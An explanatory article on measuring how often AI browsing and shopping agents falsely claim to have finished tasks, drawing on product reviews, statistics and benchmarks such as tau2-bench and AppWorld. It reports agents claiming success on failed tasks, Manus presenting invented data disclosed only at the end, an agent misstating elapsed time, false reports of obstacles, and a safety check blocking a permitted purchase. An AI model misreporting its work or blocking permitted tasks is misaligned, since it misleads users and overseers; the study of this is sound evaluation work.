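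Many requests have several parts, so the sheet needs a rule for which part decides the verdict. The simplest rule is to base the verdict on the part that matters most to the user and put the rest in a notes column. In the Tom's Guide test with the DoorDash lunch, the reviewer also asked ChatGPT agent to plan a family trip to San Diego, "book everything" and save an itinerary in Google Docs. The agent wrote the itinerary with booking links and left the final confirmation to the reviewer. The verdict on the trip is "not checked", with a note that the itinerary was delivered.

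When the user asks for information, the answer is both what the agent delivers and the claim to be checked. An agent that returns a table of laptop prices is claiming that those are the prices, even if it doesn't say the task is done. The tester has to compare the table with the shops' pages, and a table that looks finished but hasn't been compared is scored "not checked".

Each new attempt gets its own line, with a note of any help. Lee's grocery order needs two lines, one for the open failure at the login page and one for the order that ChatGPT agent placed after he logged in. A single line would leave out either the failure or how easily he fixed it.

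Lee's next task shows the difference between a refusal and a blocked attempt. He sent a photo of a malfunctioning Philips smart bulb and asked the agent to replace it. The agent tried to do the task, but an automatic safety check blocked it on the grounds that he "never asked to buy a Philips Hue bulb or visit Amazon", although he had. If a block like this makes an agent give up, the tester should record an open failure, because recording a refusal would suggest the agent had judged the request unsuitable.

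### Three tasks on three browsers

A Consumer Reports review suits this method well because the reporter gave the same three tasks to Atlas, Comet and Copilot Mode, an AI feature of Microsoft's Edge browser. Comet and Copilot Mode each tried one task twice, which makes 11 attempts to score.

The email task is the easiest to judge. The reporter set up a Gmail account for the test and asked each agent to summarise the last five emails. All three summaries were accurate, so all three count as done and claimed. Atlas clicked through the messages one at a time and took about two and a half minutes. Comet asked the reporter to connect the account and then took about 40 seconds, so it probably read the emails through that connection without operating the Gmail website. Its success is weaker evidence that it can use web pages.

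For the second task, the agents had to open the pages for two 14-inch laptops, a Samsung and a MacBook Pro, and compare their prices, battery life and ports. Atlas opened the right pages and made an accurate table in just over two minutes. Comet also made a table on its first try, but admitted that it couldn't reach the manufacturers' product pages. Since the task required opening those pages, this was an open failure, even though the user got a table. On its second try, Comet listed official pages as sources but suggested that the user ask it to open them again for more accurate details. The reporter found the results untrustworthy but didn't identify a wrong figure, so the second try goes under "not checked".

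Copilot Mode first offered a "general comparison" and then asked for permission to browse Samsung's site. The whole process took six and a half minutes. The article criticises the delay but doesn't say whether the final table was right, so this attempt is also unchecked.

The third task was to book a table for two at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson at 7 pm that Saturday. Copilot Mode got stuck for more than two minutes on its first try, an open failure, but succeeded on its second, according to the reporter. All three agents chose the same restaurant, Blanco, and each needed the reporter's contact details to finalise the booking.

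The article doesn't mention a confirmation from Blanco for any of the three bookings. If the reporter had completed them all for the same evening, the restaurant would have been holding three tables for one person, and the article doesn't mention cancelling any. The reporter may have stopped at the last screen in some of the tests. All three bookings go under "not checked", although a reader could easily think that each agent had booked a table.

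### Loops, early stops and twelve contacts

Ars Technica published a test of Atlas in October 2025 and a similar test of Chrome's auto browse in February 2026, both scored out of ten. Across six scored tasks, Atlas had a mean of 6.83 and a median of 7.5. Auto browse had a mean of 6.5 and a median of 7.

The failures described in these tests are more informative than the averages. Some were loops, in which an agent repeats the same few steps without making progress. Android Authority's reviewer noticed that a delay between ChatGPT agent's click and its effect can start a loop. The agent treated the click as failed and clicked again. Two clicks on the "back" button took it to the site's homepage, and it restarted the search.

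When an agent gets stuck in a loop, the person watching usually loses patience and stops it. The attempt then counts as an open failure, but if left alone, the agent might have either admitted defeat or declared the task finished. Since stepping in could turn a false completion claim into an open failure, the sheet should record who ended the attempt.

Tasks that the agent stops early are harder to score. In the Atlas test, the agent entered only 12 contacts from 164 emails. A reviewer can't work out the share of the job it finished from those two numbers, because some emails contain no contact details and others repeat the same person's. To count the contacts it missed, someone would have to go through the emails by hand.

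The same incomplete list can get a different verdict depending on what the agent says about it. "I entered 12 contacts and stopped before the end" reports an open failure, while "I've added the contacts from your emails" is a false completion claim. A user who knows how many emails there were will probably notice that 12 rows are too few, but would be less likely to notice if the agent had entered 90.

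The oddest failure is auto browse "pretending that more time has passed", in the words of the Ars Technica article. Reviewers need a clock to check a claim about elapsed time, because a screenshot can't settle it. If an agent asked to watch a page for an hour reports after ten minutes that the hour is up, it has made a false completion claim, even if everything it reports seeing on the page is true. If the false statement appears only in the agent's running notes and not in its final message, it belongs in the notes column.

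Agents made false statements partway through tasks in other tests too. Schmitt-Bush noticed that ChatGPT agent reported connectivity issues after the pages had fully loaded. A tester should record this false report of an obstacle, but it wasn't a claim to have finished anything.

### Scoring the tests of Manus

The agent Manus became famous in March 2025, when its makers billed it as the first fully autonomous "general agent". Early opinions of it differed. Fortune (2025) wrote that user tests had revealed unreliable performance. Three months later, Purnell (2025) wrote about it in Bloomberg's newsletter under the headline *China's Manus AI Agent Shows Much Promise in Test*. Both could be right, since an agent can be good at research and bad at ordering dinner. A reviewer would need to know which tasks each verdict was based on before putting it on a scoring sheet.

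In TechCrunch's test, Manus failed a series of tasks but didn't claim to have completed them, and the reporter could see that it had failed. Manus performed terribly, but these tasks still belong in a review of false completion claims. Leaving them out because the agent made no false claim would make the false-claim rate among failures look higher than it was.

In Business Insider's test, Manus produced a report containing invented data and disclosed this only at the end. A reader who stopped after the main findings would not know the data was invented.

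Manus admitted the problem in what it gave the user, so the fairest verdict is an open failure, with a note that the disclosure came late. Scoring it as a false claim would also be reasonable, because the report presents invented figures as findings on the pages where they appear. A tester should pick one rule before starting and show how the total would change under the other. The note also matters to users, who can learn from it to read reports to the end.

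A test by the United Nations University (UNU) went better, but it shows that an agent can finish a research task and still leave claims unchecked. Manus researched and wrote an analysis of Llama 4, a family of AI models from Meta, without constant prompting. The reviewer thought this remarkable, but also found that the analysis leaned towards critical views and that Manus hadn't adequately checked some sources, such as Reddit posts claiming inside information about benchmark manipulation. Manus delivered the analysis it was asked for, but the sheet should list the accuracy of its statements about Llama 4 as "not checked" until someone has compared them with better sources.

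### The results side by side

The table below collects the main reviews. "None reported" means that the article doesn't describe such a case, though one may have occurred. Ars Technica's marks don't translate into verdicts, so its rows list the failures instead of counts. The table has no column for refusals because the rows with counts contain none.

| Review and product | Attempts | Done and claimed | Not done but claimed | Open failure | Not checked | Purchases or bookings confirmed by an outside record |
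|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports, Atlas | 3 | 2 | None reported | None reported | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Consumer Reports, Comet | 4 | 1 | None reported | 1 | 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Consumer Reports, Copilot Mode | 4 | 1 | None reported | 1 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Tom's Guide, ChatGPT agent | 5 | 1 | None reported | None reported | 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Ars Technica, Atlas | 6 scored tasks | Marks only | Depends on the message about the 12 contacts | Loops, early stops | Marks only | None reported |
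| Ars Technica, auto browse | Scored tasks | Marks only | Possible, about elapsed time | Marks only | Marks only | None reported |
| TechCrunch, Manus | Several | None reported | None reported | Throughout | None reported | None reported |
| Business Insider, Manus | 1 report | None reported | Possible, under a stricter rule | 1, disclosed late | None reported | Not a purchase or booking |

The one success in the Tom's Guide row is a meal plan with a grocery list, which the agent exported to a spreadsheet. Counting it as a success is generous, because the reviewer had the list but doesn't describe comparing its prices with the supermarket's. The other four tasks (the San Diego trip, the lunch, the Labubu toy and the driving licence appointment) were purchases or bookings, and the article doesn't show an outside record for any of them.

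The first four rows contain 16 attempts. Five were done, two failed openly and nine were not checked. Eight of the 16 were attempts to buy or book something, and none has a confirmation from the business in the published article. So the agents did best on the tasks that reviewers could judge by reading the result alone, and the reviews provide little evidence about tasks where a false completion claim would make the user lose money or a restaurant reservation.

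The reviewers did not check nine of the 16 attempts, so it is unknown whether the agents made false claims in those. The number of attempts with a false claim is probably much lower than nine, because in several of them the agent handed over the last step and so had no reason to say that it had finished. Even if the reviewers had checked all 16 attempts, that would be too few to estimate the rate of false claims precisely.

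### What a mark out of ten leaves out

Atlas's mean mark of 6.83 out of ten reflects several qualities, such as speed, how much help the agent needed and how useful the result was. An agent can lose three points for being slow and still tell the truth throughout, so the mean doesn't show that Atlas failed, or misled its user, about a third of the time.

If six tasks have a mean mark of 6.83 and a median of 7.5, at least one of them scored 5.5 or less. The six marks add up to 41, and the middle two add up to 15. The top two must be at least 7.5 each, which leaves at most 11 points for the bottom two. The averages don't show whether the agent admitted the failure on that low-scoring task.

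Suppose an agent received this invented set of marks, which has the same mean and median: 10, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 2. Suppose also that it failed the last two tasks. Its false-claim rate among failures is zero if it admitted both failures and 100 percent if it reported both tasks as done. A reviewer who catches a false claim might take off a few more points, but the total would not show why.

Marks out of ten can reward false reports if the reviewer doesn't check what happened. A reviewer who never opens the cart will give an agent that falsely reports filling it the same mark as one that did fill it, and a lower mark to an agent that admits it couldn't.

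The averages are also poor evidence that Atlas was better than auto browse. They differ by a third of a point, or two points in total across six tasks. Scoring a single Atlas task two points lower would erase the difference, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree by that much.

Larger scoring exercises have the same problem. Kazlauskas (2026), in *Agentic Capability Report*, scored 45 AI browsing tools for Decodo, a company that sells web-scraping services. Each tool first received up to two points for each of ten capabilities, based on its maker's documentation. Hands-on tests could then lower the score. A capability that failed outright dropped to zero, while one that worked but crashed or froze lost a point.

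A zero could therefore mean that the company never advertised the capability, or that it did and the tool failed. The "claims" in this scoring are the company's statements about its product, not the agent's reports that it finished a task. Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, covers the Decodo report under a title that ends "despite claiming they can", which a hurried reader could misread as saying that the agents lied about their work.

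Hale reports that transactions had the lowest average score of the ten capabilities, 0.43 out of 2, and that agents often reached the checkout without completing the purchase. This fits the hands-on reviews, where the agent often stopped at the payment page. But an average of 0.43 could come from about 19 tools scoring one point each or about ten scoring two, and either way it doesn't show how many tools told a user that an order had been placed when it hadn't.

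A count of finished tasks is much clearer than a mark, but it isn't enough to calculate a false-claim rate. According to Kazlauskas, the coding agent Devin finished only two of ten tasks in real testing. A reader would still need to know what Devin said about each of the eight failures.

### Failures that a watcher can see

Most of the failures these reviewers reported were visible to someone watching. Copilot Mode got stuck on a booking, Comet said it couldn't open the product pages, and the loops were visible on screen. This is mildly good news for users who watch the agent. ChatGPT agent, for example, showed users a running trace of its actions, according to the AI Agent Index, so they could see it going wrong before it wrote its final message.

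But reviewers mostly watched the agents work, so they mostly found the failures they could see. A reviewer can see an agent stuck in a loop, but has to open the cart to find out that it's empty. The published articles don't show whether checking every success as carefully as The Verge's reporter checked the Etsy cart would have left the table much the same or added several entries to the "not done but claimed" column.

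Tests in which the outcome is always on the screen avoid this problem, but they cover different tasks. *Can Agent Conquer Web?* (2025) tried Atlas on browser games including Sudoku, 2048 and Flappy Bird. A game such as 2048 shows the score, so the tester doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. The researchers studied how well Atlas understood the rules, controlled the cursor and keyboard, adapted to difficulties and followed written instructions. They didn't study whether it reported its results truthfully, and a tester can infer little from a good score at 2048 about whether an agent will notice that a restaurant booking didn't go through.

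A general verdict is even harder to use. According to The Decoder, The Verge tested several AI browsers in December 2025 and found that none performed complex tasks reliably. That finding is useful to buyers, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that gives up and says so from one that falsely reports success.

A reviewer can learn more by leaving some tasks unwatched. The reviewer picks tasks where a mistake would do little harm, such as filling a cart with no payment card on file, sets a time limit and walks away. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the reviewer saves its last message and checks the account. Running the same tasks again with someone watching but not helping would then show how many of the failures a watcher would have caught.

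## Estimating a rate from field tests

Dividing the number of false completion claims by the number of failed tasks gives the share of failures that the agent reported as done. Dividing it instead by the number of tasks the agent reported as done gives the share of those reports that were false. The two rates are easy to confuse, and they can differ widely for the same agent.

### Two rates from the same count

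Take two invented agents that each try 100 tasks. Both report all their successes, and both also report half of their failures as done.

| | Agent that finishes 80 tasks | Agent that finishes 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 70 |
| False completion claims | 10 | 35 |
| All success claims, true and false | 90 | 65 |
| False-claim rate among failures | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate of success claims | 11% | 54% |

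If *s* is the share of tasks an agent finishes, *f* is its false-claim rate among failures, and it reports every success, then

error rate of success claims = *f*(1 − *s*) / (*s* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

For the weaker agent, that is 0.35 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 54 percent. Both agents misreport the same share of their failures, but the weaker one fails much more often.

A user who reads "your table is booked" needs the error rate of success claims to judge whether to believe it. The false-claim rate among failures is more useful for comparing how two agents behave when something goes wrong.

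The two rates can rank agents in opposite orders. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on test websites that they had altered to make tasks harder. One agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw only screenshots, and another, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, read pages as text. The Gemini agent declared the run finished in 28 percent of its classified failures, compared with 78.5 percent for the Claude agent. But 66 percent of the runs the Gemini agent declared finished had failed, compared with 58 percent for the Claude agent. The Gemini agent completed only 13 percent of its tasks, so it made few true claims of completion, and false claims were a larger share of the total.

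Some studies divide by a third total, the number of all responses. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), which examines how language models report on tools that failed, gives false success as 22.8 percent of all responses. Counted that way, the two invented agents would have rates of 10 and 35 percent. A reader who sees "a false-success rate of 10 percent" has to find out which total was used.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated rate. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, found that Operator finished 100 percent of their tasks on Apple's website and 35 percent on Booking.com, but they didn't measure how often it falsely claimed success. If Operator had reported half its failures as done, none of its success claims would have been false on Apple's website, compared with 48 percent on Booking.com.

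The false-claim rate among failures also depends on the tasks. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), easier tasks had higher false-success rates because agents claimed completion after looking around very little. So a tester should publish both rates, the counts behind them and the task list.

### What ten tasks can show

If an agent makes one false completion claim in ten tasks, the estimated rate is 10 percent, but the result is also consistent with true rates of 3 percent and 30 percent. An agent with a true rate of 3 percent would make exactly one false claim in ten tasks about 23 percent of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 30 percent would do so about 12 percent of the time.

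A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method behind it should produce ranges that contain the true rate in 95 percent of repeated tests. For yes-or-no results like these, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

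For one false claim in ten tasks, that is about 2 to 40 percent.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −9 to 29 percent for the same result, and a negative rate is impossible. If the tester finds no false claims in ten tasks, the formula gives a range from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to make one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items and found that this formula made error bars too narrow. Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method did much better.

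Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results with 15 to 100 items. Below 15, Arawjo's software doesn't report any statistics. That cutoff is partly a judgement call, but it would exclude most hands-on reviews. In a ten-task review, the interval is useful mainly because it shows that "10 percent" is too uncertain to quote as a finding.

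An agent can also have a substantial rate of false claims even if a test finds none. Suppose a tester checks 21 tasks and finds no false claims. If the true rate were 13.3 percent, this would still happen one time in twenty, so the one-sided 95 percent upper limit is about 13 percent. The two-sided 95 percent Wilson interval reaches 15.5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a rough estimate of the one-sided limit. Getting that limit below 1 percent takes 299 checks with no false claims.

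These examples count every task in the total. The two rates defined above each use only some of the tasks, so their intervals are wider. In the ten-task example that opens the previous section, the error rate of success claims was one in seven, with an interval of 3 to 51 percent. The false-claim rate among failures was one in four, with an interval of 5 to 70 percent. The published reviews scored in that section include only five checked success claims among their 16 fully counted attempts. All five were true, which still leaves an upper limit of 45 percent on the error rate of success claims.

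### Tasks that fail together

All these intervals assume that tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Tasks in a single review rarely are, because they share a tester, a product version, a prompt style and usually a browser session.

Suppose a reviewer asks a remote agent to fill carts at five shops but forgets to log in to any of them. The agent fills five guest carts and reports each time that the items are in the user's cart. The reviewer records five false claims in five tasks, but all five result from the missing logins, and a reviewer who had logged in might have recorded none. The five results therefore provide little more evidence than a single result would about how often the agent misleads users in general.

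Statisticians often describe this loss of precision with a design effect. If each review contains *m* tasks and the results within a review have a correlation of *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would provide the same precision. With ten reviews of ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, the design effect is 2.8, so the 100 tasks provide about as much precision as 36 independent ones.

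The effect was much larger in a study of language models playing games, reported in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026). Many of its trials shared a prompt and a game, and allowing for this made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. Shopping errands may be less alike than those trials, but a large count of similar errands can still make an estimated rate look more precise than it is.

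The usual remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single results. *Failure-Transparent Agents* does this with 100 groups of responses, one for each task, so that several answers to the same task don't count as separate evidence. This method works poorly with few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common correction for grouped questions still gave unreliable ranges in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the grouping gave reliable ones. No correction can make up for having a single review by a single tester, because one review doesn't show how much the results would change with a different tester.

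### Which results get published

Suppose an agent's report doesn't match what happened on 2 percent of tasks, and 1,000 reviewers each try the agent on ten tasks. The chance that a reviewer sees no mismatch is 0.98¹⁰, or about 81.7 percent, so about 183 reviewers see at least one.

Reviewers who find a mismatch have a better story to tell, so they are more likely to publish. If all 183 of them publish but only a fifth of the others do, readers get about 346 reviews, and 53 percent contain a mismatch, even though every review may be accurate. Pooling the tasks is better than counting the reviews, but the 346 reviews contain about 200 mismatches in 3,460 tasks, or 5.8 percent, which is still nearly three times the true rate.

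Readers can't estimate the true mismatch rate from the published reviews without knowing how many reviewers didn't publish. If every reviewer published, a true rate of about 7 percent per task would also produce at least one mismatch in 53 percent of ten-task reviews.

Selection is probably weaker for assigned product reviews than for forum posts. A journalist with a deadline will usually publish whatever happened, though they still choose which tasks to describe. If forum users each tried one errand and posted only when it went wrong, their posts would show a 100 percent failure rate for any product.

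### The false claims that nobody finds

An estimate can also be too low because some claims were never checked. Suppose an agent makes 20 success claims, and a reviewer checks eight and finds one false. Dividing by 20 gives 5 percent, but that treats the 12 unchecked claims as true. Dividing by eight gives 12.5 percent, which is a fair estimate only if the reviewer picked the eight at random. Reviewers are more likely to check claims that look suspicious or are easy to check. Without knowing how the reviewer chose, a reader can conclude only that between one and 13 of the 20 claims were false, or 5 to 65 percent.

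Akkil and colleagues describe how the makers of the agent Browser Use, when benchmarking it, had an automatic evaluator label each task "success", "failure" or "unknown", then reviewed only the failures and unknowns by hand. That review could change a failure to a success but never the reverse, so any false success stayed in the total. A reviewer who rechecks only the tasks that looked wrong will also leave false successes in the count.

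Testers also tend to watch the agent more closely than ordinary users do, and when they step in, they can prevent a false claim that the agent would have made to a user who wasn't watching. So the rate of false claims in a field test can be lower than the rate for ordinary users, even if reviewers check every claim.

Nobody knows how far these errors offset the effect of selective publishing. To estimate a rate, a tester has to prevent both by finalizing the tasks and promising to publish before seeing any results, and then checking every claim the agent makes.

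### A task list fixed in advance

The list of test errands should cover the errands the rate is supposed to describe, in sensible proportions. If the tester has 200 candidate errands and time for 100, drawing 100 at random is better than picking the interesting ones. Each entry should give the website, the exact prompt and the record the tester will use to judge the result. Nobody should change the list after the first run.

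Task instructions need careful wording. Akkil and colleagues audited an older set of web tasks and found an instruction to "book" a hotel near the Louvre when the intended task was only to find one. An agent that took the word literally would have tried to make a reservation. Akkil and colleagues changed the verb, named the website and replaced fixed dates with dates a set number of days ahead. Relative dates matter in a field test that runs for several weeks, because a date three months away takes more clicks to reach in a calendar than one next Tuesday.

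The tester also has to check that each task is still possible. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 tasks from an older benchmark and found 47 percent invalid or out of date. Asking a language model to write new tasks doesn't avoid the problem. Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *WebFactory*, generated tasks in four ways and tried them on actual websites. The share of workable tasks rose from 31 percent when the model had no information about the site to 86 percent when it had both a description of the site and its data.

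A shop can sell out overnight, so a person should try each task by hand on the day of the run, stopping before the final button. If the agent fails, the person should try the task again straight afterwards. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live website mixes what the agent couldn't do with what the site didn't allow, and these manual checks help separate the two.

An attempt that fails because of the site still belongs in the count of claims. If a shop sells out while the agent is working and the agent reports that the order went through, it has made a false completion claim. Akkil and colleagues let a person help only with anti-bot checks and allowed another try only after an outside obstacle such as a site outage. Those rules are good for measuring ability, and a field test of claims should adopt them, but it should also save and score the agent's message from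 the blocked attempt before starting the new one.

### Running and scoring the tasks

Each shop needs a dedicated account with an empty cart, a known address and one payment card with a low limit. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents in benchmark runs charged flight bookings to the wrong credit card. Having only one card rules out that error, so testers who want to study it should make it a separate task. Testers should log in before every run or before none, and record which they chose. Websites also change with the visitor's location, so all runs should come from one country.

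Nobody should watch or help while the agent works, except where the written rules allow it, so each attempt needs a time limit. Akkil and colleagues recorded Operator tasks lasting from 29 seconds to about 23 minutes, and Xue and colleagues saw it take up to 44 minutes on hard tasks. A 45-minute limit would have let nearly all of these finish. An attempt that reaches the limit counts as an open failure unless the agent had already claimed success.

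Repeating some tasks in new sessions shows how stable a result is, but repeats are a poor way to enlarge the sample. A tester who runs one lamp order five times learns a lot about that order but little about restaurant bookings.

After each run, the tester saves the agent's final message, the outside record and, where the product allows it, a screen recording. Xue and colleagues ignored agents' final responses when judging task success because those responses often contained invented details. A test of completion claims needs the final response, but only as the claim to check against the outside record.

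Two people should then score every attempt separately. Judging the messages and the records on different sheets helps keep a confident message from influencing how a scorer reads an ambiguous email. Xue and colleagues used at least two people for each task and a third to settle disagreements. Akkil and colleagues reached 95.9 percent agreement between reviewers using written criteria for every task. Even at that rate, reviewers would disagree on about 16 of 385 tasks. If the true rate of false claims is 10 percent, the test would find only about 39 false claims, so the third person's decisions on those 16 tasks could noticeably change the estimated rate.

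Scoring with a language model would save time, but the model is likely to make errors on false claims of completion, where they matter most. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that such judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished, and a false completion claim reads the same way. Arawjo warns against running statistics directly on a model's scores, even when they agree closely with people's, and recommends correcting them with a random sample of human scores. For a few hundred tasks with records to check, scoring everything by hand is simpler and safer.

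### How many tasks it takes

For a rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the usual approximation for the number of independent tasks is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

Estimating a rate of about 10 percent to within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 385 tasks (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², rounded up). Smaller tests with the same observed rate give less precise estimates.

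| False claims | Tasks | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| 4 | 40 | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 39 | 385 | 7.5% to 13.5% |

A hundred tasks may be enough for many purposes. They would take about a quarter of the work and still show that the problem is common enough to matter but doesn't happen every time.

To estimate the error rate of success claims, the tester needs 385 success claims rather than 385 tasks. The stronger invented agent claims success on 90 percent of its tasks, so it would have to attempt about 428 tasks.

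The false-claim rate among failures is much harder to estimate, because a good agent has few failures. Measuring a rate near 50 percent to within 3 points takes about 1,070 failures. An agent that finishes 80 percent of its tasks would need more than 5,300 attempts to produce that many. A margin of 10 points takes only 97 failures, or about 485 attempts.

A tester can collect failures faster by including tasks that can't succeed, such as booking a table at a full restaurant, where the agent should report that no table was available. These tasks need to be reported separately from ordinary errands, because combining them would raise the share of success claims that are false for any agent that ever reports a failure as a success. The result also applies only to that kind of failure, since an agent may correctly report that a restaurant is full and still fail to notice that it never submitted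 a form.

Repeating tasks increases the number of runs required. If the tester runs every task twice and the two results have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1.5. Matching the precision of 385 independent tasks then takes about 580 runs, two for each of 290 tasks.

Field tests have to be done quickly because companies keep changing these products. If four hundred tasks are spread over six months, the resulting rate might combine three versions of an agent and not be accurate for any of them.

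### What the test costs

The agent's computing time is likely to be a small part of the total cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 benchmark runs, or less than $2 a run. At that price, 385 runs would cost about $700. However, consumer products charge by subscription or credits and may limit monthly use.

People's time costs more. If preparing a task, trying it by hand, checking the records and scoring it twice takes 25 minutes in total, 385 tasks take about 160 hours, or four weeks for one person. That is probably more time than any publication would spend on one review of a product that may not exist a year later.

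The 22 orders in Dentsu's test of shopping agents averaged about $84 each, so the goods for 385 similar orders would cost roughly $32,000. But testers can detect most false completion claims without buying anything. An agent can misreport what it did with a cart, a saved draft or a form that the tester built, all of which are free. A cheaper plan might include 300 of these free tasks, 60 bookings and 25 purchases, with the goods costing about $2,100.

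The overall rate would then mostly reflect carts and forms. Even if the agent made no false claims about the 25 purchases, the upper limit on its false-claim rate for purchases would be 11 percent. The tester should report each kind of task separately, because an overall rate would hide how few purchases were tested.

### Sparing the merchants

Cancelling the orders gets most of the money back, but it moves part of the cost to the shops. Someone may already have packed the parcel, and a small seller may lose a payment fee or turn away another customer who wanted the last item. A restaurant that holds a table for a test on a Saturday night can lose a real booking. Ten cancelled orders would affect a one-person Etsy shop much more than a large supermarket.

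Cancellations can also spoil the test. A shop that sees a new account place and cancel several orders may suspect fraud and block the account. Later tasks at that shop would then fail because of the earlier cancellations.

*ClawBench* (2026) takes a more considerate approach. It gives the agent a fake credit card and runs it in a browser that intercepts the final request, so the researchers can examine the order without the shop receiving it. This works well for checking whether the agent filled in the checkout correctly, but less well for checking its report. The shop never sends a real confirmation, so the test can't show whether the agent would have read one correctly. The method also needs a browser that the tester controls, which rules out products that run in the company's own remote browser.

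When a purchase has to be real, the tester can order things that someone will use, such as groceries for a food bank, without returning them. Bookings should be for quiet hours, spread across many restaurants, and cancelled as soon as the tester has copied the record. Asking a few businesses for permission beforehand is better still, since a willing restaurant can read out the booking from its records. But businesses that agree may have simpler websites or more patient staff than the rest, so the tester should report which ones knew about the test.

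## What benchmarks find about false claims of success

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many AI systems and score by the same rules. It avoids most of the work of a field test because the researchers usually control the database or website and can look up what happened there, without phoning a restaurant or waiting for a parcel. Several studies from 2026 compare what the agent reported with what the database or website shows. Their figures for false claims range from 3 to 76 percent, partly because the agents did different tasks and partly because the studies count claims differently.

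### Customer service for a simulated airline

Most of the runs in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* come from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, a refund or a different flight. The agent plays the company's representative and can look up and change records in a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state the task requires, and the agent passes only if they match. Eight families of models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs.

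The study searches the agent's closing message in each failed run for phrases that claim success or admit failure. "Successfully", "all set" and even "has been" count as claims of success, while "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" count as admissions. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counts as unclear. A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with this sorting in 91.5 percent of them.

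| Type of company | Runs | Failures | Reported as done | Admitted | Unclear | Estimated error rate of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from the study's counts, assuming that agents reported every success and that none of the unclear messages was a claim of success. The study's airline and retail figures are slightly inconsistent, with retail given as 48 percent in one place and the two together as 44 to 52 percent in another.

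The agents falsely claimed success on about 45 percent of the airline and retail tasks they failed. But they completed most of the tasks, so only about one in nine of their success claims was false. A customer who saw only the 45 percent figure would be much too doubtful of a message that a refund had gone through.

The telecom rate in the table may be low because the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which makes a false report easier to expose. If so, a shopper who can see the cart fill up should receive fewer false reports than one who has walked away. But the study has only one set of tasks of this kind, with 15 false claims, and presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

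The rate of false claims also varied widely by model. GPT-5.2 reported 13 percent of its failures as successes, compared with 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It tended to reason that the requested change should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

However, the method labels a run a false success whenever the task failed and the agent used a phrase that sounds like success, without checking whether the sentence was true. Operator's purchase of eggs for Geoffrey Fowler could be mislabeled this way. In a task of this design, the run would fail because the database would contain an order that nobody had requested. A message that eggs "have been" ordered would then count as false success, although the agent had ordered them. The manual check suggests that most of the labels are sound, but the category is a little broader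 than false claims of completion.

### How AppWorld arrives at 75.8 percent

The highest figure in the same study comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in imitation apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents write code that calls the apps directly, without looking at a web page. Automatic tests check whether the right records changed. An agent can enter "success" or "fail" in a database instead of writing a closing message, so its claim is easy to identify.

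The 75.8 percent doesn't cover all of AppWorld, or even all of the failures in it.

| Runs included | Number |
|---|---|
| All published runs examined | 8,190 |
| Runs by the two agent designs that sometimes entered "fail" | 3,510 |
| Those in which the agent entered "success" or "fail" | 2,468 |
| Those in which the task had failed | 1,879 |
| Failed tasks that the agent entered as "success" | 1,425, or 75.8% of 1,879 |

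The study leaves out two other agent designs because the only outcome they ever entered was "success", so the entry didn't reflect their own assessment of the work. That is reasonable for a study of self-assessment, but it makes little difference to a user why an agent always reports success, and including those designs could only have increased the number of false claims.

Leaving out runs with no entry, by contrast, raises the figure. In 1,042 runs by the two remaining designs, the agent stopped partway and entered nothing. If all of these runs failed, counting them as failures without a false claim of success lowers the false-claim rate among failures to about 49 percent. The study's figure therefore measures only how often these agents reported success when they failed and reported a result.

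The two designs entered "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries (71 percent) were wrong. This rate is far higher than the 11 or 12 percent estimated for the airline and retail tasks, mostly because the two designs seldom finished the work. Their models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were also much older than those in the customer service runs.

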